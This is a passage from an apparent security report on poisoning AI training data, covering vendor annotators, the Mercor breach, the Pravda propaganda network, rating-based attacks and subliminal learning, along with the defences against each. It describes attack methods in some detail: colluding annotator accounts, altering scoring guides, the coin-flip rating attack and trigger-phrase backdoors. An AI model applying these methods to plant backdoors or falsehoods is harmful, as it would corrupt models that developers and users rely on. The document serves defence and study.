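Before placing a large order, the buyer should pay for a small one and have at least two people label each item independently. The buyer should also mix in some items whose correct answers it knows. Disagreements and wrong answers show how careful the workers are and whether the instructions are clear. If workers write full answers, two honest people will produce different texts, so a second person has to review each answer instead.

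A trial is a good test of carelessness and a poor one of malice, because an attacker can work honestly until it is over. The buyer should therefore keep re-checking a random share of every later delivery, without telling workers which items it will check. How much this helps depends on whether a checker can recognise poison on sight. If a delivery contains *k* poisoned items, the buyer re-checks a share *r* of all items, and a checker recognises a poisoned item with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

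1 − (1 − *r* × *q*)^*k*

With a re-check of 5% of the items, the formula gives these results:

| Poisoned items in the delivery | Checker always recognises poison | Recognises 1 in 10 | Recognises 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 22% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |

Crude poison belongs in the first column of percentages. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, each poisoned example was a harmful question with a trigger phrase, followed by a harmful answer, which a reviewer could hardly miss. A single false preference between two reasonable answers is much harder to recognise, because honest annotators also disagree. The clean-label poison described earlier would fall in the last column or be even harder to catch, since every label is correct. If checkers treat the one poisoned item they catch as a mistake and only correct it, the other 49 stay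 in the dataset, so the buyer should check everything else from the same account.

Duplicated labelling can fail when an attacker controls several accounts. Suppose 100 workers label 100,000 items, each item goes to two workers chosen at random, and one attacker controls five of the accounts. The chance that both workers on an item are the attacker's is (5 × 4) / (100 × 99), or about 0.2%, so the attacker will supply both labels for roughly 200 items. The attacker can find these items by comparing the five accounts' task lists, then give matching false labels only for them, so comparing the labels won't reveal the attack.

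Two hundred examples would be more than enough for the weaker fine-tuning attacks, provided the attacker can also get the trigger into them. With 1,000 workers, the expected number falls to about two. Random allocation across a large pool is a strong defence, but only if the attacker's accounts are spread through the pool. A group that applies together and joins the same project may make up a large part of a small team. The candidates who appeared to be sitting in one room could also undermine duplicated labelling, which relies on two accounts belonging to two unconnected people.

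Workers can also defeat duplicated labelling without malicious intent, by using the same chatbot. A worker paid by the item can save time by submitting a language model's answers as their own. If two workers do this with the same model, their answers will tend to agree, and the buyer will take the agreement as a sign of quality. The dataset then reflects the tendencies of a model that is not listed among its sources. If someone has poisoned that model, the dataset may also carry the effects of the poisoning.

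The vendor can discourage workers from using a model to write their answers by recording how long each answer took and whether the text arrived in one paste, or by having them do sensitive work in supervised sessions on machines without outside access. It should tell the buyer how it measures the practice and what it has found. A vendor fails here if it bans the practice in the workers' contract but does nothing to enforce the ban. If the buyer permits help from a model, the worker should name the model used for each item so that the buyer can find those items later.

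### Why to keep a second supplier

A second supplier lets the buyer stop using the first without stopping the project, and the need to do so can arise suddenly. Buteau writes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that after Meta invested in Scale AI, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave the company because rival laboratories feared leaks. Scale's labelling had not necessarily become worse, but a competitor now had a stake in the company that knew what Google was buying.

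How a buyer divides work between two suppliers makes a large difference to the risk of poisoning. If each supplier produces half of the dataset, an attacker can poison it through either one. Halving a supplier's share does not make its poison harmless, because the effect of poisoning in fine-tuning depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If the second supplier instead relabels a random part of the first one's work, an attacker needs access to both to avoid disagreements between their labels.

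Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 10%, while the chance that both are is 0.25%. The second figure assumes the failures are independent, but they may not be, because freelancers may work for both companies and both may run the same software. The breach at Mercor came through a software library that thousands of companies used.

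### Experiments with malicious annotators

Souly and colleagues trace attacks on preference data, a kind of post-training data, to Rando and Tramèr in 2023. In this attack, a malicious annotator rates harmful answers as better whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase, and otherwise judges normally. The annotator doesn't write the final model's answers, so the attack works only if the preference model learns from the false ratings and the language model then learns the harmful behaviour from the preference model.

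Other work has removed some of those obstacles. In the same year Wan and colleagues attacked T5, an early language model, by poisoning the examples of instructions and answers used to train it. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make it treat words and phrases the attackers chose as negative. In 2024 Fu and colleagues built a benchmark for attacks on preference learning and also found them feasible. Their benchmark included direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate preference model. Souly and colleagues complain that studies of this kind often report the poisoned share without the number of examples, the figure a buyer needs.

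The fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed between about 50 and 1,000 poisoned examples. Fifty is less than 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000. An annotator who completed 20 items a day could produce 50 within a week and 1,000 in about ten weeks. Neither amount of work would look unusual in the records of a long project.

Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to catch the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests. The models' scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A buyer who fine-tunes a small model on the trial data and examines its behaviour would have to guess the trigger almost exactly to find the backdoor.

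Subtly bad work can do harm even without a trigger. In an experiment that Penningtons describes, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with nothing to indicate that the code was insecure. The model then gave unsafe answers to questions unrelated to code. An incompetent subcontractor could supply that many bad examples without any malice, though one dishonest programmer would struggle to. Unlike the effects of a backdoor, this damage appears in tests that lack a trigger, so a buyer has a fair chance of finding it.

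All these experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a fixed number of examples at will, so their success rates don't reflect the effect of a vendor's reviewers, duplicated labels or random allocation. They write that outside contractors "could potentially be infiltrated" and that how feasible this is in practice is "less well studied" than poisoning through the web. The suspected infiltration at Mercor makes getting hired, the first part of such an attack, look quite achievable, but it isn't evidence of how much poison would have survived review.

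### The Mercor breach of March 2026

An attacker can also get in without being hired. In March 2026 a hacking group known as TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Developers typically download it millions of times a day. The code harvested login credentials and could spread further. It was removed within hours of its discovery, but by then it had affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

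On 30 March Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. By 2 April Mercor had confirmed the breach and said outside specialists were investigating. How Lapsus$ obtained the data was unclear, though security researchers believed TeamPCP had begun working with the group. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. It also claimed to have source code and database records.

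It is less certain whether the thieves took any laboratory's training data. A personal blog that draws on public reports (ajing, 2026) describes 84 workspaces with training data, scoring guides and preference judgements that Mercor had produced for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. Nolan treated such claims as unconfirmed. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, also considered it unclear how much annotated data had leaked. He reported an alleged asking price of $1 million for non-exclusive use.

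One intrusion at Mercor worried several competitors at once, because its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, and OpenAI began to review its own work with the company. Contractors sued over the exposure of personal data such as social security numbers, with press counts ranging from five lawsuits to at least seven. Meta had still not resumed work in late July, according to 茄子, and a headline in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described Meta as a lost customer.

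Mercor's revenue nevertheless grew 70% from a year earlier, to $614 million in the first half of 2026, and in July it was in talks with investors at twice its previous valuation. Most of its large customers evidently stayed, or others took their place. A laboratory in the middle of a project may have no other supplier with the same experts, which is a reason to arrange a second supplier before needing one.

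### The dispute over Chinese customers

Later in the year, attention shifted from the theft of Mercor's data to the company's customers. In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spent roughly $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure came from two entrepreneurs in the industry who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is rough at best. About 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from Chinese laboratories. Other American firms also had Chinese customers, including AfterQuery, which received at least $50 million in recurring revenue from them.

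Mercor has also been planning an office in Asia, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In November, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* noted that some American vendors supplied Chinese labs with practice environments as well as labels, and that nobody had separately estimated this part of the trade.

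By early December, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI had publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian article based on Forbes. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese clients but said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His figure may cover a different period from the 2% reported in August. The critics compete with Mercor, so their complaint should be treated with some caution.

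For a buyer worried about poisoning, the nationality of a vendor's other customers matters less than what the vendor keeps separate between customers. A rival customer normally cannot write to another customer's dataset, but it might learn what that dataset looks like from shared staff or reused material, which would help anyone trying to make poison that blends in. The buyer should therefore ask whether customers' projects share managers, annotators, instructions or storage, and should put any promised separation in the contract.

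### What the same access could have allowed

The published accounts of the March breach describe theft, and none of those cited here reports that anyone altered training data. But intruders can sometimes use stolen credentials to change files as well as read them, and it is unclear what permissions these intruders had.

An intruder with write access could have replaced a few hundred examples in a dataset awaiting delivery. A change that small would be easy to overlook next to a claimed theft of four terabytes. If Mercor hashed and signed its files only on export, the poisoned version would have arrived with a valid signature. An intruder could also have created or approved worker accounts and used them to submit poisoned examples later through the ordinary process.

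Changing the instructions might have been more effective still. Annotators follow a scoring guide, and one added sentence could lead hundreds of honest people to prefer the wrong answer in a particular situation. Duplicated labelling would not expose this, because annotators following the same guide would agree with one another. A buyer should keep its own signed copy of the guide and compare it regularly with the version the annotators see.

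Even read-only access helps a poisoner. The scoring guides, review rules and examples of approved work show what passes inspection, and a contractor could use that knowledge months after the vendor had closed the breach. Unlike an extortionist, who has to announce the theft to get paid, a poisoner has every reason to stay quiet, so the lack of any report of altered data is weaker evidence than it may seem.

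After a breach like this, a buyer should ask the vendor when the intruders had access, which accounts could change data during that time, and which accounts were created then. Deliveries from before the breach are safe from these intruders if the buyer's own copies still match the hashes made on receipt. The buyer has no earlier hashes to check data that the vendor produced or stored during the breach, so it should have somebody other than the vendor review or relabel that data before training on it.

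## Collecting your own data, and who can still tamper with it

The Mercor breach is an argument for collecting data without vendors. An organisation that does this no longer has to trust a vendor's staff, subcontractors and systems, but it still has to trust the people who write the web pages, rate the answers or appear on camera. Some of these people face fewer checks than a vendor's annotators do.

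### The case for self-collection

A hospital might train a classifier on scans from its own machines. Each scan would go from the scanner to the archive and then to the training set, handled only by people the hospital employs or supervises. A purchased scan might have passed through another hospital, a broker and an annotation firm first.

The hospital also knows how its staff took each scan. It can compare the file with the appointment book, the machine's log and the patient's notes, so anyone who slips in a false scan has to forge entries in several systems. If a scan looks odd, the hospital can ask the radiographer who took it. A buyer usually has only the paperwork that came with the data.

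The hospital can also start its records earlier by hashing each file when the scanner writes it, whereas a vendor may do so only on export. A later check will then reveal any change made after the file was written. Outsiders may also not know that the hospital is building a dataset, which makes it hard for them to target the dataset with poison.

### Collecting and authoring

Collecting data means choosing, fetching and storing it, which is separate from authoring it, or deciding what it contains. The hospital comes close to doing both, as does a company that records its own engineers reading a script. An organisation that crawls the web controls the crawler, but strangers write the pages. Its records may give the correct address, time and hash for every page, including one that an attacker wrote for the crawler to find.

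The usual forms of self-collection differ in how much of the data the organisation creates itself. The controls below include delayed ingestion, which means holding new data back for a set period before training on it, and separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone.

| Form | What the organisation controls | Who else can shape the content | Main controls |
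|---|---|---|---|
| Own web crawl | Which pages the crawler fetches, and when | Anyone who can publish on those pages | Delayed ingestion, agreement between independent sites |
| Sensors and vehicle fleets | The devices and their software | Anyone who can alter the scene or reach a device | Signing at capture, limits per place and device |
| User conversations and ratings | Which conversations enter training | Every user | Limits per user, delayed ingestion |
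| In-house annotators | Hiring, instructions and access | Individual annotators, and staff who can edit the instructions or the stored labels | Two-person labelling, separation of duties |
| Commissioned recordings | The script, the place and the performers | Performers and crew | Signing at capture, a second person at the session |
| Generated data | The choice of model and the prompts | Whoever trained the model or wrote text that goes into the prompts | A record of model and prompt for each item, tests of the trained model |

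### The organisation's own crawl

When people download pages from somebody else's list of links, attackers can take over lapsed domains between the curator's check and the user's download. An organisation that runs its own crawler and stores each page on the first visit avoids that gap. It can also keep its crawling schedule secret, whereas Wikipedia's schedule for making copies is public. But nobody has checked the pages beforehand, and the crawler will collect pages from a lapsed domain that an attacker already controls as it would from any other site.

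A website can also serve crawlers different text from what it shows people. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* describes tools that some site owners already use to do this in self-defence. Nepenthes leads crawlers through an endless loop of links full of meaningless text, Iocaine serves poisoned links to visitors it identifies as crawlers, and Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends them into a maze of machine-written pages. An auditor who opens the address in a browser may therefore see a normal page when the crawler stored rubbish. Auditors should read the stored copy, and the organisation should fetch a sample of pages again through an ordinary browser to compare the two.

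In 2026 some opponents of AI began to organise. Poison Fountain, a project started in January, tries to trick crawlers into collecting text that damages models. A source of The Register, quoted by Futurism, said its members work for major American AI companies. If that is true, some of them may know how developers clean their data. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Coordinated posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to tell users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit regards the group as satire and has taken no action against it.

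Governments have similar plans. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under American, British and EU sanctions. One proposal was to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents are plans and don't show how much the firm built, but Bloomberg found three imitations of Wikipedia, which their hosting company later blocked.

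It is much less clear whether any of this has changed a model through training. Rambler considers the effect impossible to prove, since most large AI companies rarely comment on it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large developers filter their data heavily, so the damage may fall on narrower systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often have fewer checks. Random rubbish cannot plant a backdoor because it has no common trigger, so its effect should depend on its share of the data, which is tiny in a large crawl. A few hundred documents that all teach the same rule would be more dangerous, and a group with 46,000 followers could write them in an afternoon.

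Delayed ingestion helps against poison on moderated sites. The organisation stores a page, waits perhaps two months, fetches it again and discards any text that has since been removed. Reddit says recent improvements to its detection have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and a crawler that waited would have avoided at least some of them. The delay achieves little on a site the attacker owns, because nobody there will remove the poison.

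The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources for such checks to avoid crawled data. This makes sense for a bank or a hospital, which can usually do without a crawl of its own. But the advice is hard to follow completely, because an open language model that the bank downloads and fine-tunes has already been trained on somebody else's crawl.

### The Pravda network: retrieval and training

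The best-studied attempt to fill the web with text meant for machines is the Pravda network, an estimated 150 to 190 pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Meduza (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, researchers at the American Sunlight Project recall finding the sites so awkward for human visitors that they suspected another purpose, which they named "LLM grooming", the mass production of false stories to influence language models.

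Such text can reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval, when the chatbot searches the web while answering and relies on the pages it finds, or through training, when the model learns from the text beforehand. Controlling training data does not affect retrieval, and a chatbot can cite a Pravda page without having learned anything from it. The operator can keep the network's pages out of retrieval by blocking the sites, but has no comparably easy remedy once a model has learned the text.

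People often confuse poisoning a model's training data with poisoning the web pages it retrieves to answer a question. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim less than 24 hours later. That is far too soon for the page to have gone through training, so the chatbots must have retrieved it, and the example doesn't show poisoned training data as the title suggests. DuckDuckGo's summary must also have relied on retrieval, since it draws on current web pages.

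Most published figures on Pravda also come from chatbots that can search. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on a test of ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread, as The Decoder describes. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 34% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48% and declined to answer in 18%, according to Riddle Russia. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda sites.

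A second audit produced far lower figures. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

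They also disagree about the cause. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps "data voids". They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because better sources were lacking, and they found little sign that grooming had succeeded. The two explanations are compatible. Someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, and the researchers accept that people may create gaps deliberately.

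Later tests support the idea that the result depends largely on which questions are asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers contested topics with little or no mainstream reporting. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about the claims of one sanctioned Russian outlet, and that roughly one in six supported them. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found the network cited in only two of 30 queries. These figures mean little without the list of questions, and they don't measure training.

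For training, the best evidence is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those articles are a tiny share of an archive that takes in about 2 billion items a month, but they are a lot of text on a few narrow subjects.

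DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned such text. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. The test couldn't settle the question for Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the articles appeared. The model did reproduce, almost verbatim, an article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab found no sign that the model had learned the nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger.

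Common Crawl contains propaganda, and some of it gets into models, though much apparently doesn't. DFRLab's test doesn't show that Pravda's pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers, as DFRLab claims, because a model that can recite an article from its first sentence may still reject the article's claims when a user asks about them.

Some developers now exclude the Pravda network by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions, then also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Topic filtering matters because the same claims appear on other sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known outlets missed most of these results, since mainstream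 sites carried such content too. The best language model did better, with an F1 score of 0.73 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Smaller models tended to misclassify pages that discussed a claim as pages that supported it.

### Trusting what many sites agree on

The NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only when many websites carry the pair. This makes poisoning more laborious. With a threshold of five sites, an attacker would need 1,250 placements to plant 250 pairs, and could not do it with a single blog.

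Counting the sites that carry a story would not defeat the Pravda network, which publishes the same material on about 150 sites that the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes as "seemingly independent". The network's stories would appear better supported than a true report in one local newspaper.

The obvious fix is for the developer to count publishers, by grouping sites that share an owner, a server, a page template or long stretches of identical text and counting each group once. Machine translation makes this harder, because copies in different languages have no wording in common. Honest publishers also copy, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources. These contributors may have no connection to the network,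 but their articles add no independent evidence.

The table compares three ways of counting. Apart from the size of the network, the numbers are invented.

| What the crawler finds | Sites | Publishers | Original sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false story on the whole Pravda network | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| The same story, repeated by five unconnected sites | 155 | 6 | 1 |
| A news agency's photograph in 40 newspapers | 40 | 40 | 1 |
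| A local newspaper's own report | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of five, counting sites lets in the false story immediately, and counting publishers lets it in once five outsiders have repeated it. Counting original sources would keep the story out but would also reject the agency's photograph and the local report. Somebody would also have to trace each claim back to where it first appeared, which might be feasible for a few hundred contested claims but not for trillions of tokens.

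The rule also works poorly for ordinary prose, because most paragraphs on the web appear only once and a strict threshold would discard nearly all of them. Developers often remove duplicate text before training, so they would have to count the copies before that step. Agreement is useful for checking captions and specific factual claims. For general text, a limit on the number of documents from any one publisher is more practical. With a limit of 50, an attacker needs at least five publishers that look unrelated to place 250 documents.

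### Sensors, vehicle fleets and commissioned recordings

An organisation that owns its cameras can sign recordings at capture. A chip in the camera holds a secret key and signs the hash of each file, together with the time and the device's number. Anyone who later changes the file, even with full access to the storage, breaks the signature.

Signing doesn't help when the scene itself is false. ExecutiveGov cites an article from West Point's Modern War Institute on how an enemy might alter the appearance of its vehicles in images used to train target-recognition software. The camera would work properly and the signature would be valid. Signing also wouldn't stop the attack on industrial intrusion detectors described earlier if the attacker feeds in the false signals before the device signs them.

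Vehicle fleets put many cameras in public places. Suppose a carmaker collects pictures of stop signs from its customers' cars, and an attacker puts a small yellow sticker on a sign at a busy junction. Hundreds of cars will record the sticker. If people label the pictures correctly, the sticker alone probably does little harm. But if software infers the labels from what drivers did, an attacker with a few cars could also supply false labels by repeatedly driving through the junction without stopping. The carmaker can limit how many pictures it uses from each place and each vehicle, compare new pictures with older ones of the same junction, and test each source's data separately.

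Commissioned recordings offer more control, since the organisation chooses the room, the script and the performers, but the performers and crew can still interfere. A performer could wear a trigger, such as the sunglasses or earrings mentioned earlier, to every session without arousing suspicion. Somebody would usually also have to mislabel the files to plant a backdoor. A second person should attend the session with a list of permitted clothes and props, the crew should sign the files before leaving, and somebody who wasn't there should attach the labels. These controls are precautions, since the threats to fleets and recordings described here are scenarios and laboratory demonstrations rather than incidents.

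### User conversations and ratings

Systems that learn from their users have the worst record of data poisoning. Users ruined Microsoft's Tay within a day, and a delay of even a week between conversation and training would have prevented it. The spammers who tried to mislead Gmail's filter relied on volume, so the natural defence is to limit how much any one sender can contribute.

Attackers can still tamper with current chatbots, although these look safer because users mostly influence them by rating answers that the model writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. The attacker rates the false statement highly and the true one badly, and the developer later trains on these ratings along with everybody else's. The false answer has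 to be possible but uncertain, because training on an answer that the model already gives every time would hardly change it.

The researchers tested this on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 200 poisoned examples among 2,000. One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. On questions with two possible answers, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip instruction. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

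For false financial news, the number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share of the total. Mixing 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate, though the untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time.

The results are much weaker when the model has to answer in its own words. When asked open questions about the wag or the financial news, it reverted to its answers from before the attack, even with up to 2,000 poisoned examples. With 5,000 in a dataset of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. But for insecure code, 200 poisoned examples were enough to make 60% of the model's programs switch off the check that a program has reached the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it something new.

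The training method also matters. The main experiments used a method that learns from single ratings. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers, the attack on the invented animal reached only 11% in two-choice questions and 5% in open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, which seems to overstate them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports modest results for this method, even though the attackers there wrote the poisoned answers themselves. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the backdoor worked 30% of the time in a Pythia model and 7% in a Qwen model. Both models had learned to prefer the poisoned answer on nearly all the training pairs, but they seldom produced such an answer to new prompts.

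An attacker could therefore realistically use ratings to nudge a coding assistant towards bad coding practices, but ratings are at present a poor way to plant a false fact that users will come across in ordinary conversation. The tests used small open models, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot see.

If a developer uses at most five ratings from any account, an attacker who needs 100 must run 20 accounts. This is not hard when accounts are free, so the limit works better if the developer uses ratings only from accounts that are several months old or have paid. The developer can also discard ratings of answers that mostly repeat text from the user's own prompt, as the answers in the coin-flip attack do. When ratings are first used to train a separate preference model, training that model and the language model on different data can weaken the attack, according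 to *Best-of-Venom* (2024).

The NSA wants user feedback to meet the same security standards as other training data. It also suggests that a sudden change in a system's performance points to an attack, while a gradual change points to natural drift. This test would have identified the attack on Tay, but an attacker who spreads 200 ratings over six months causes no sudden change.

### In-house annotators

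Employees who label data in the organisation's own office are easier to identify than a vendor's remote workers, because their manager knows their faces and an impostor would struggle to share an account. The people who can alter the labels are the annotators and the staff who write the instructions, settle disagreements or administer the storage.

In the closest documented failure, a project manager at the vendor Mercor put his relatives on the payroll. He was discovered because the payments to contractors didn't match the customer's bill. An in-house team sends no bills, so similar abuse might go unnoticed for longer.

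Two-person labelling is also weaker in a small team. With six annotators there are 15 possible pairs, so two who collude will be assigned the same item one time in 15. In a dataset of 20,000 items, they would control both labels on about 1,300, more than any of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier required. A small team should have someone outside it add a third label to a random share of the items.

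The person who settles disagreements between annotators also needs oversight, because they have the final say on every disputed item. Under separation of duties, this person labels nothing, doesn't see who gave which label and cannot edit the stored files. The storage administrator, who can edit them, should have no say in the labels. NSA also recommends checking the certificate of the signed database before every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abandon the run and audit the whole database.

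### Data generated by a model

Organisations increasingly use a model, either their own or another developer's, to write training examples. Anyone who influenced the model can shape this data, and so can anyone who wrote a document included in its prompts. For example, if a company asks a model to write questions about customers' emails, the customers can shape those questions.

A reviewer can at least read the examples, but reading may not be enough. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains and repeats the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers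 and separators, so a filter for mentions of cats would find nothing to remove. After a "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies, it names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues worked with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The trait passed on only when the added set was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one configuration, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, compared with 13% without a system prompt and 9% before training.

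The title of the 2026 paper may still be too strong. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service fine-tunes them, so outsiders can't say whether the same explanation holds for these models. The demonstrations also concern harmless preferences for animals, and none of the results above shows an attacker using number lists to plant a dangerous behaviour.

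An organisation that trains on generated data should record the model version, system prompt and any source documents used to generate each example, since the examples themselves may look normal. It should then test the trained model with the system prompt used in training and with others, because a trait passed on through the data may appear only with the training prompt.

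## What restricting the sources costs

An organisation that stops taking free data from strangers has to pay for its data, wait for it or do without some of it. It can find out the price before signing a contract, but gaps in coverage and losses in model quality are harder to foresee and may appear only after training.

### Licences, company records and expert labour

Publishers seldom disclose what they charge for training rights, so most of the publicly known figures come from press reports of a few very large deals. The two News Corp figures below are from The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. The next two are from Storyboard18's *Big Tech vs. Publishers*, which quotes a brand consultant, Rishi Sen.

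| What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp's archive and current articles (Meta) | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| News Corp's content (OpenAI) | More than $250 million over five years |
| The New York Times' content (Amazon) | At least $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith's content | At least $16 million or so a year |
| A failed startup's messages, files and emails | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
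| An hour of general annotation (2023) | $1 to $50 |
| An hour of expert work | About $130 |

The publishers' prices are probably higher than the cost of training text alone, because most of the deals cover other things too. Meta's deal with News Corp also lets it show current articles in its AI products. According to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*, the Washington Post's agreement with OpenAI covers summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT and doesn't mention training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, sees training becoming a smaller part of them.

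The best-known deals are also unusual. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of an independent Australian publisher, calls News Corp's agreement with OpenAI an exception. Sen thinks a chatbot with a million monthly users could afford $0.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over a few well-known publishers and many smaller ones. This is one consultant's estimate, but it is more useful to most buyers than the price Meta pays. A buyer who also wants a source record for each article should budget for it separately.

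The price for company records comes from the 财闻 article on the hunt for failed startups' internal data. Kandpal and Raffel took the annotation range from a 2023 press report. Mercor said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average for expert work. It pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, so its customers probably pay about $130 an hour.

### Commissioning a whole pretraining corpus

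A developer who wanted to know the author of every sentence could in principle hire people to write the training text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what this would have cost for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with no time for thought or research, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries:

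cost = number of words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

A thousand words therefore cost about $2.14. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a trillion tokens would cost about $1.6 billion and take 200,000 people a year. The leading open models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

Kandpal and Raffel compared these sums with the cost of training, which included hardware, energy and, for some models, the developers' salaries. For every model, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. For eight of the ten companies, the text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it would have cost more than all of it. Some of these companies have since grown a great deal, but the training sets have grown too.

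The estimate is deliberately low. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. Kandpal and Raffel were arguing that authors deserve payment, not writing about poisoning, but their figures show that commissioned text is too expensive to be a general defence for pretraining. They also point out that most web pages carry no machine-readable author's name, so a developer would often not know whom to pay or whom to trust.

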